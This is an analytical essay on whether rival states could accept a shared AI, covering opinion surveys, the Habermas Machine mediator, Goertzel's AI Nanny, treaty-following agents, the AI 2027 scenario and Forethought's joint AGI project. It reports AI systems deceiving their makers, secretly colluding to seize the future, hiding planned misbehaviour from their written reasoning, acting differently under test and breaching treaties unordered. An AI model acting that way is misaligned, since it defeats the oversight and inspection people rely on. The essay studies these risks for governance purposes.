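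A more conventional British survey found much less enthusiasm. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that only 40% of more than 2,000 adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. About as many (41%) thought AI dangerous and did not want it in public services at all. Both surveys can be right, because people who like the chatbot they chose may still dislike one chosen by the state. They would have even less say in choosing an AI shared between countries.

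### National pride and the builder's country

Lundgren and Tallberg first asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules on AI. Those who disagreed showed essentially no preference, a milder response than one might expect from nationalists. Perhaps they saw little threat in a treaty on AI, though they might feel more threatened by an AI that could order their country to close a military laboratory.

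Acceptance probably depends on which country builds or controls the AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. People who distrust a government to regulate AI would presumably also be wary of an AI built by that country's companies. The European Union may be trusted more partly because people don't see it as a contender in the AI race.

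Experts show this kind of suspicion too. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Those who had studied in the United States trusted the Chinese government and three large Chinese technology companies significantly less than those who had studied in China did. The researchers from Chinese universities also trusted Western companies more, and distinguished less between Chinese and Western companies.

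The same survey suggests that experts may misjudge what ordinary people will accept. On a scale from 0 to 3, the AI researchers surveyed gave the United Nations 1.74 for trust to shape AI in the public interest. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), based on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported ratings of 1.06 for the UN and 1.56 for the U.S. military. The specialists who would design a shared AI might be comfortable placing it under the UN, but the American public at that time trusted its own armed forces more.

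None of this measures willingness to obey a foreign AI. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) comes closer, since it asks Chinese users the same kind of questions about DeepSeek, a Chinese system, and ChatGPT, an American one. But it asks, for example, whether they would share their feelings and ideas with the chatbot. A Chinese student might be happy to let ChatGPT correct her essay but object to its having any part in a ruling on the South China Sea.

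The Global Dialogues also found that about 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. This gap should worry anyone planning a shared AI. People can trust a chatbot's answers about cooking without trusting the company behind it. But if a shared AI ruled against a country, that country's politicians and newspapers would focus on who had built it.

### The Habermas Machine

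Citizens might accept an AI more easily if it helped them to reach a decision of their own. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with the *Habermas Machine*, a mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can make political decisions legitimate. Tessler and colleagues published the results in 2024. The machine works with small groups and goes through several steps:

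1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the state should provide free childcare for everyone.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how much each person would like each draft, and the machine combines these predictions into a ranking for the whole group.
4. The participants read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
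5. The first model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the machine ranks them again to find the one most likely to win broad agreement.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments took place in April and May 2023 with a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes only the sample in a replication as representative. The topics included immigration and national pride.

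*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is a real but modest advantage, since 50% would have been a tie. Groups were less divided after the process. Revised statements received more approval than first drafts, and the extra time people spent did not explain the difference.

The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, it gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. This may be a welcome courtesy in a British discussion of childcare, but between countries it would be a political question, because the smaller country would usually be the minority.

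How the machine combines people's preferences also matters. Suppose three people from Large and two from Small have to agree on a statement about shared fishing grounds, and the machine correctly predicts the score out of 10 that each person would give each of three drafts.

| Draft | Each person from Large | Each person from Small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Large | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
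| Favours Small | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |

If the machine picks the draft with the highest average score, the compromise wins. If it compares the drafts two at a time and counts which one each person prefers, the draft that favours Large beats the compromise by three to two. The language model's drafts and predicted scores are the same in both cases. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses work by Palomo Hernández, who makes the general point that such choices build in a particular idea of what a discussion is for.

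Another critic, Volpe, objects to aiming for consensus at all. He reads Habermas as saying that people should not have to steer a discussion towards agreement. This objection seems weaker for states, which often need a text that everyone can sign, but it still has some force. A machine that searches for the wording most people will accept may find vague wording, like the wording that the WTO's judges later had to interpret.

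Many people may also refuse to take part. In another experiment, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, people who were told that AI would help to run a discussion became less willing to join, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They never saw the AI at work, so this shows only how people react to the idea. But if a mediator appeals mainly to those who already like AI, the rest of the country will not feel bound by the agreements it produces.

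### From British groups to rival countries

All the participants in the Habermas Machine experiments lived in one country, and their agreements had no consequences for them. Some later work tries to include more people. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate for people, because even with a fast AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks people how far they would trust such representatives to speak for individuals, communities, organisations and whole worldviews.

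An AI representative would save citizens time, but they would no longer read each other's views, which is part of what makes mediation work. People in the British groups changed their minds after doing so. If my AI representative and yours reach a compromise without us, neither of us will have changed our minds, and we may both reject it.

At least one project has tried AI mediation in a bitter conflict. In 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues used language models and online discussions to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. About 138 people took part, and they produced joint statements that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. This is encouraging because few disputes are harder. But the participants already worked for peace, so they were much easier to bring together than their governments or most of their neighbours would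 be, and the statements were not binding.

The Global Dialogues also include people from different countries, but each participant speaks about AI as an individual. Indian and Pakistani participants, for example, are not asked to divide a river between their countries. A more telling test would put ordinary citizens of two rival countries into the same groups and have them divide something real, even if only a sum of money for charities in each country.

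### How far public opinion would move governments

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that government policy on AI often differs from what citizens want, and that the American approach differs most, even when compared with American opinion. This seems right on safety. Americans preferred safety to innovation by 17 points, so a politician might lose votes by ignoring that preference.

But a president could satisfy that preference with strict safety rules at home. Since Americans hardly cared whether the rules were national or international, public opinion gives the US government little reason either to join a common authority or to stay out. This resembles the permissive consensus of the early decades of European integration, when most people left the matter to their leaders. Those leaders wanted integration, whereas the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. The Chinese public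 leans mildly towards national rules, but its government can more easily ignore public opinion, whichever way it leans, because it does not face competitive elections.

In the other five countries, a government that wanted common rules would probably have public support. These countries could not create an effective shared AI without the two leaders, but they could start one among themselves, much as WTO members set up a substitute appeal court.

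Governments also respond to how strongly people feel, which averages don't show. Suppose 60% of a country's voters approve of a shared AI, but only one in fifty of them would change their vote over it. The AI then cuts the country's fishing quota, and the 5% of voters who depend on fishing all vote on that issue alone. If the government keeps the agreement, it gains the votes of 1.2% of the electorate and loses those of 5%. It may well break the agreement even though most citizens support it.

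### After a decision against one's own country

Neither Starke and Lünich nor Lundgren and Tallberg told people that a decision had gone against their own country, so their results cannot show whether support would continue after such a decision. There is reason to think support would fall even if the AI were perfectly impartial.

Suppose that 60% of people in each of two countries initially support a shared AI. Each ruling against a country lowers support there by 6 points, and each ruling in its favour raises it by 2, because people notice losses more than gains. After ten rulings, five for each side, support has fallen to 40% in both countries. The numbers are invented, but with evenly split rulings, support would fall in both countries whenever a loss lowers it more than a win raises it. Gellner remarked that nations notice the wrongs they suffer more keenly than the wrongs they commit,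 which suggests that losses would usually have the larger effect.

A human court faces the same erosion, so the question is whether it would be worse for an AI. It might be, since Starke and Lünich's participants were less willing to accept the same budget from an AI deciding alone. But the erosion might also be milder, because people who lose before foreign judges can blame the judges' nationality. To settle much of this, researchers could tell people in several countries that either an AI or a panel of foreign judges had ruled for or against their country in a trade dispute, then ask whether their government should comply. They could repeat the experiment with a territorial dispute.

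The subject of the dispute would probably matter a lot. Colombia accepted a ruling on frozen fries far more readily than Hungary accepted one on asylum seekers.

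## Proposals for an AI that rival states build and govern together

Most proposals for a shared AI are meant to stop great powers from fighting each other or from building something that destroys everyone. These matters are closer to territorial disputes than to trade disputes over frozen fries. Some proposals would give the AI more power than any court or central bank has ever held, while others would only make each country's own AI systems obey the same treaty.

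### Parkhill's peace computer and Goertzel's AI Nanny

In 1966 the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, which anticipated much of cloud computing, according to History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing*. The American armed forces were then linking their computers into one large command system, and Parkhill thought the Soviet Union might be doing the same. He suggested that in a more rational future the two countries could connect these systems under the United Nations and use them to police an arms control agreement and help run peacekeeping operations.

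A link that let the UN see what American forces were doing might also let Soviet officers see it. Either side could also feed the system false data. Parkhill's machine would have established facts and given advice, but governments would still have made the decisions.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) later proposed a machine that would make many of the decisions itself. He worried about the Singularity, the point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that regulators are too slow to stop them. In his view, a country that gave up dangerous research alone would only give its rivals an opportunity. He therefore wanted an AI that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to make the Singularity go well.

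He described the AI Nanny as only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Apes might not call that mild. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots, with connections to factories, self-driving cars and buildings. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Its programming would also limit it in several ways:

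- It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- It would stay open to thoughtful people who told it that it had misunderstood its goals.
- It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The majority rule protects humanity as a whole better than it protects individual nations. If a strong majority means two-thirds, more than 5 billion people would have to object before the AI held back. If everyone in a country of 80 million opposed a decision about their own country, they would make up only 1% of humanity. Even China and India together have about a third of the world's people. The rule would therefore offer almost no protection that matters to someone who believes a nation has a right to govern itself.

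Goertzel accepted that the Nanny would require something like a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did. He found both routes conceivable, and expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders saw how dangerous technology had become. He thought the world was moving towards greater unity, "albeit in fits and starts". Since then, however, Britain has left the European Union and the United States has disabled the WTO's appeal court.

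But if one country could install the Nanny by itself, its rivals would have the same reason to attack first as in the race Katzke and Futerman describe, so fear could lead to war as easily as to consent.

Rivals would also suspect the builders of adding a secret command that made the AI obey them alone. Goertzel replied that adding one would be foolish, because others might capture and torture the developers to get the password. That is a weak deterrent, since a government can guard its engineers. His other answer, to develop the AI through an open and international process, is better. He offered no remedy for a fatal flaw discovered after the Nanny had started work, writing only "Oops."

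According to the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of *Friendly AI*, an AI that keeps humane goals however intelligent it becomes. Goertzel thinks a machine forbidden to redesign itself is much easier to build, and this restriction probably avoids some of the difficulty. But the Nanny's rules depend on ideas that nobody knows how to program exactly, such as what most people would oppose.

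Some versions also lack the 200-year limit. In his abstract for *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), Goertzel allowed that people might design the Nanny to prevent the Singularity for ever.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more modest design would leave each government with its own AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on power grids, for example, American and Chinese agents would both refuse to carry one out, even if their governments ordered it.

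The paper's main concern is agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law, which it calls "henchmen". Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it calculated that its government would benefit. Outsiders could not tell this apart from a deliberate violation, so even an honest government would struggle to show it had kept its word. Governments could also exploit the confusion. The paper cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated a task to AI, and AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than humans did. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell a newspaper about them, and a loyal AI would be less likely to do either.

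The paper describes one way for an agent to check its plans before it acts:

1. It looks for treaty clauses that its goal or plan might breach.
2. It works out what those clauses could plausibly mean in the situation.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body, and rank the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
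5. If the risk is too high, it refuses or looks for another plan.

The level of risk that governments accept would matter a lot. If they allowed actions with a 5% chance of breaking the treaty, and agents took 1,000 such actions, about 50 would break it. A human embassy might face a few such choices a year, but a large group of agents could face thousands a day.

#### Who interprets the text

Each agent would interpret the treaty for itself to decide what it may do, but its reading would not bind another state or a court. It could apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require reading a treaty in good faith and giving its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Governments could also write their own rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up a body to settle disputes. The paper expresses hope that independent human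 experts would keep the final say.

Agents that all followed the treaty could still disagree about what it means. Developers often train AI on people's reactions to its answers, which can teach it to tell users what they want to hear. American and Chinese agents might therefore each prefer readings that suit their own government. Some American courts also interpret treaties by somewhat different methods from those in the Vienna Convention, and the English and Chinese versions of a treaty may not match exactly.

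If the two governments' agents disagreed about whether a satellite ground station counted as "critical infrastructure", an arbitration body could decide, and every agent could apply its ruling the same day. But the arbitrators would have much the same power as the WTO's judges. A government that disliked a ruling could retrain its agents to ignore it, without having to block the appointment of arbitrators.

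The parties could avoid some disputes by writing a much longer treaty. An agent can consult thousands of pages quickly, so negotiators could include separate rules for a single military base or undersea cable, and conditional rules for technologies that do not yet exist. The paper acknowledges that governments may not have time to write such a treaty or may not agree on its terms, and that a longer text can contain more contradictions.

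Some evidence suggests that AI can do the legal work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest for law students, and the judges gave them average to superior scores. The arguments were clear and well organised but weaker in legal analysis. In a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o gave great weight to precedent, as law students did but professional judges did not. Given the American complaints about precedent at the WTO, governments would want to settle how much weight the AI should give precedent before they signed.

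#### How one side checks the other's agents

Governments could publish the instructions they give their agents, but each would still need to know that the other's agents were running on those instructions and would continue to do so after inspections ended.

Reading an agent's written reasoning would not settle the matter. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could correctly describe how to identify customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, but had not used that method to reach their own answers. When pressed, the models revealed that they had searched the literature generally and relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits. In other experiments, models that researchers penalised for openly planning to misbehave learned to leave the plan out of their written reasoning.

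*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments could instead test the agents until satisfied with their conclusions, regardless of how the agents reached them. People accept human judges on a similar basis, since nobody can read a judge's mind. But some AI models already behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas a judge usually cannot tell which of his cases are tests.

Inspectors could also examine the agents in use, but a country would need very few agents to cheat. If it ran a million agents and 20 of them ignored the treaty, inspectors who picked 3,000 at random would have only about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the 20. To have a 50% chance, they would have to examine about 34,000. They would find none if the country ran the 20 in a data centre it had not declared.

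Some violations would be much easier to notice than others. A country that stopped receiving the technology its partner had promised would know within weeks. A country would also notice a cyberattack, but it might not be able to prove whose agents carried it out. If the treaty banned using AI to speed up AI research, a violation inside a government's own network could stay hidden for years.

A government could also bypass its treaty-following agents by giving the forbidden task to people, a private company, or another ministry's software. The paper suggests a treaty could require governments to regulate private agents too. It also recommends that the treaty name the agents it covers and make each state legally responsible for them. Otherwise, an agent skilled in law might conclude that the treaty did not apply to it because only states had signed.

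This design would require states to give up less sovereignty than any other here, since no foreign official would give orders to anyone. Even the Trump administration might find it tolerable. But a government that can easily retrain its own agents is not tightly bound by them, so the arrangement would still depend on checks that nobody yet knows how to make reliable. The paper itself calls today's agents too brittle for the task.

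### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes two governments that share an AI they cannot check. The story splits into two endings after American researchers find signs that their company's most advanced AI is deceiving them.

In the "race" ending, the United States keeps using the system because it fears losing its lead over China. By 2029 both countries rely on AIs far more capable than any human. The two countries follow their AIs' advice to end the arms race and replace both systems with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. They start to destroy their old chips and build new ones that can run only Consensus-1. The public is relieved, but the two AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, dividing the future between them in proportion to their power. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills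 almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans go back to AI systems whose reasoning they can read. The two countries' AIs still negotiate a treaty, which special chips will enforce, and the Chinese AI secretly betrays its makers. American officials learn of the betrayal from their own AI.

The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is. It is useful because the agreement in the race ending looks so good from outside. War is a real danger, neither rival controls the new AI, both powers expect to gain, and the public approves. The governments lack only a way to check the system and a way to undo the agreement, and they are ruined as a result.

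It also shows why approval from both sides' AIs might provide very little assurance. Suppose each government has an AI examine the treaty system, and each AI has a 10% chance of being secretly unreliable. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are unreliable is only 1%. But if companies train them in similar ways, they will often share flaws, and that chance could be close to 10%. Mazeika and colleagues found similar values across companies' models, which makes this worry more plausible. Human inspectors, or older and simpler AI systems, would be less clever examiners but might fail in different ways.

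### A joint project to build the most advanced AI

Governments could instead share control while they are still building their most powerful system. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if the first project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) soon went on to build a superintelligence. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A project that reached superintelligence might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Whoever governed the project would then in effect govern the world, even if nobody had planned it.

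Forethought treats this as a serious possibility but not a certainty, and calls the note work in progress. If it has a fair chance of being right, the rules for running an AI project could turn out to be a constitution. Forethought argues that this strengthens the case for several governments running the project together, because if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a companion note with a draft treaty, names nine allied countries as founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are important to producing advanced chips. China, the main rival, could join later as an ordinary member, and the draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

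#### Why only democracies would govern it

Forethought thinks the United States would never give up enough power for all countries to govern the project, and that demanding this might lead the US to build AGI alone. It also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding a dictator, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and including all 8 billion adds only about two more.

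This measures how many people's values the project would represent, but not whether the rest of the world would accept its authority. An Indian voter might agree that rule by nine democracies would be far better than rule by one man and still object that India was not one of the nine.

Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This may be a reason to worry about how some governments would vote, although people who like a strong leader at home do not necessarily want to be ruled by another country's leader.

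#### Fixed and weighted votes

With one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore wants weighted votes. It also wants the weights to stay fixed, because advanced technology could let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take over. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion as real populations changed.

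The arrangement would be temporary. Under the draft treaty, members would agree on permanent rules within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought hopes that by then people will have used AI to think more about how to govern such a system. But a superintelligence might be several years old by the deadline, and whoever had controlled it in the meantime could have little reason to share it.

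### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought took much of its design from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. The United States was far enough ahead in satellite technology to build the system alone, but it wanted other countries to build ground stations and hoped to win over poorer countries before the Soviet Union did.

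Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. A limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, which required some European votes. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

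These were interim rules, and the other members had accepted them because the United States promised to negotiate new ones. It did, and from 1973 permanent agreements limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. The American company that had managed Intelsat also had to hand over the work by 1979.

A dominant country therefore gave up control of an important technology on schedule. This is a better precedent than the Baruch Plan for powerful states doing so, though the stakes were far lower. The United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it agreed to give up control later in exchange for having it early on. Its leaders may expect their lead in AI to grow, which would give them less reason to make that trade. The United States also did not have to share the satellites that mattered most to its defence, because armed forces kept their own.

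The Soviet Union never had to accept Intelsat's authority. In 1971 it launched a rival system, which stayed small. It could safely stay out of Intelsat because a telephone satellite could not disarm it, as a superintelligence could.

In one respect the allies' position is stronger now than in the 1960s, when the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they could not. American companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips, so the Netherlands could make a more convincing threat today.

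### When the largest member can block but not dictate

A large member's power depends on its share of the votes and on how many votes a decision needs. It can dictate decisions if its own votes are enough to pass them, and block decisions if the others do not have enough votes without it. The table shows a body with one large member and three smaller ones of equal size.

| Votes of the large member | Votes of each small member | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
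|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 16% | Can dictate | Can block, needs one partner to pass anything |
| 40% | 20% | Cannot block, needs one partner | Can block, needs two partners |
| 28% | 24% | Cannot block, needs one partner | Cannot block, needs two partners |

Under a two-thirds rule, a member with more than a third of the votes but less than two-thirds can block a decision but cannot pass one alone. Giving the United States a share in that range could suit both it and its partners, because nobody could impose a major decision on it, and it would need at least one partner's support to pass one.

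Forethought's draft gives the United States 52% of the project's shares. The other founding members get 15% between them, and later investors can buy 23%. The remaining 10% is for countries that stay out of the project and do not try to build frontier AI themselves. Votes are proportional to shares, except that companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, whether to amend the treaty, and what limits to put on the AI's instructions, would need two-thirds of the vote.

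This protection could disappear if only the founding members had votes at first. The American share would then be 52 out of 67, or 78%, enough for the United States to pass major decisions alone too. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree, but its draft treaty omits this second safeguard. A negotiator from a smaller country should insist on restoring it and watch closely what counts as a major decision.

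### How excluded powers might respond

China's leaders would probably see a project like this as a threat. Its members would be trying to build an AI that might disarm China, under rules that gave the United States most of the votes. Forethought itself warns that the prospect of a world government makes countries outside the project more likely to steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety, or attack data centres.

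Under the proposal, countries outside the project would receive part of the profits, access to some AI models, and a fair share of newly valuable resources, as long as they did not train powerful models without permission or attack the members. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

The promise about sovereignty has the same weakness as the promises of Fearon's rising state, because China might have no way to enforce it once the project had succeeded. In an invented example, China gets 6 if the members keep their promises, loses 100 if they break them, and loses 20 if it attacks the project first. It should then hold back only if it is at least 75% confident in the promises. Receiving benefits worth another 10 in advance, which nobody could take back, would lower that threshold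 to 66%, so this would reduce the trust China needs but not replace it.

The members could try to build their promises into the AI. The draft treaty would already forbid an AI loyal to one country or person, and *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents built to obey a treaty could make promises to share benefits nearly irrevocable. But Chinese experts would have to examine the system to believe it would keep those promises, and Forethought wants it secured so tightly that not even a state could steal it. Supervised tests might partly meet both needs, like the tests that members of the biological weapons convention might accept for an AI inspector.

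The trade ban would lead more countries to agree, but some would do so only because they could not afford to lose the trade. Their governments would find it hard to tell voters that the country had freely chosen to accept the project's authority.

Making China a founding member would deal with the threat more directly. Forethought acknowledges that this could reduce the risk of a race or a war, but expects it to slow negotiations and make sensitive information harder to share. It also assumes that the United States would refuse. That may be right, although the two countries at least agreed in 2026 to talk about the risks.

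### Whether a member could take back control

Among these designs, treaty-following agents would be the easiest to leave, since each government would keep its own agents. The Nanny would allow no exit for up to 200 years. In *AI 2027*, the two countries destroy the hardware that could run anything other than Consensus-1.

In Forethought's proposed joint project, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The members would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the nine founders, and nobody could reassemble them unless six founders agreed. Both measures are meant to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from seizing the system once it worked.

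Each measure could create new problems. If any one founder could use the kill switch, and each had a 1% chance every year of doing so by mistake or as blackmail, someone would use it in about 9% of years. Splitting the weights protects them in storage, but the computers that run the system would need all of them, and half of those computers would be on American soil. Forethought proposes the split only "if technically feasible".

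#### A right to leave that no longer works

A deeper problem is that a country might keep its right to leave but lose the ability to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI tried to seize power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI did most of this work, both could give less weight to what people wanted.

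Competition would make this hard to stop, both for companies and for armies that remove officers from their defence systems to keep up with a rival. Each step would seem sensible to whoever took it. People might still vote and own shares, but their votes would count for less once the state no longer depended on their work or taxes.

The paper is about people and the institutions around them, but its reasoning also applies to a state that has joined a shared AI. Officials who ran the power grid would retire, and nobody would train replacements. Companies would stop making software that worked without the shared system, and engineers would design new hospitals and weapons around it. After twenty years the withdrawal clause would be unchanged, but a government that used it might be unable to supply its people with electricity.

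In the earlier example, an ordinary state needed 67% confidence to join if it had a 90% chance of being able to leave safely. If that chance falls by 5% a year, it will be about 32% after twenty years. Had the chance been that low at the start, the state would have needed 90% confidence to join. But by then life outside the arrangement is also much worse. If its value has fallen from 2 to −30, the state should stay even if it is only 50% confident. It could therefore rationally renew its membership each year while trusting the AI less and less, so continued membership would be poor evidence that the members were content.

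#### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Only a few of the proposed safeguards have any record between states, and that record comes from satellites.

| Safeguard | Proposed in | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary rules with a deadline for new ones | Forethought | Worked at Intelsat |
| Extra votes needed for major decisions | Forethought | Worked at Intelsat |
| Kill switches for all founders | Forethought | Untested between states |
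| Encrypted model weights split between members | Forethought | Untested, and may not be feasible |
| Agents that obey a treaty | *Treaty-Following AI* | Promising results on legal tasks, no proof of reliable obedience |
| An AI that accepts it may have misread its goals | Goertzel | Untested at the level of power he proposed |
| Chips that run only an approved AI | *AI 2027* | Exists only in the story at that scale |

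Intelsat's deadline is only partly reassuring, because the draft treaty does not specify what happens if members fail to agree on permanent rules by then. If the interim rules continued, the country that gained most from them could hold out to keep its advantage. If they expired, the members would have to decide who kept the AI just after failing to agree on permanent rules.

Regular practice might do more than a withdrawal clause to keep members able to leave. They could run their power grids, ministries and air defences without the shared AI for a few weeks every year, much as some navies still teach officers to navigate by the stars. The exercise would be expensive, and the better the AI became, the more a country would lose by switching it off. Governments would be tempted to skip a year, which would make the next exercise harder.
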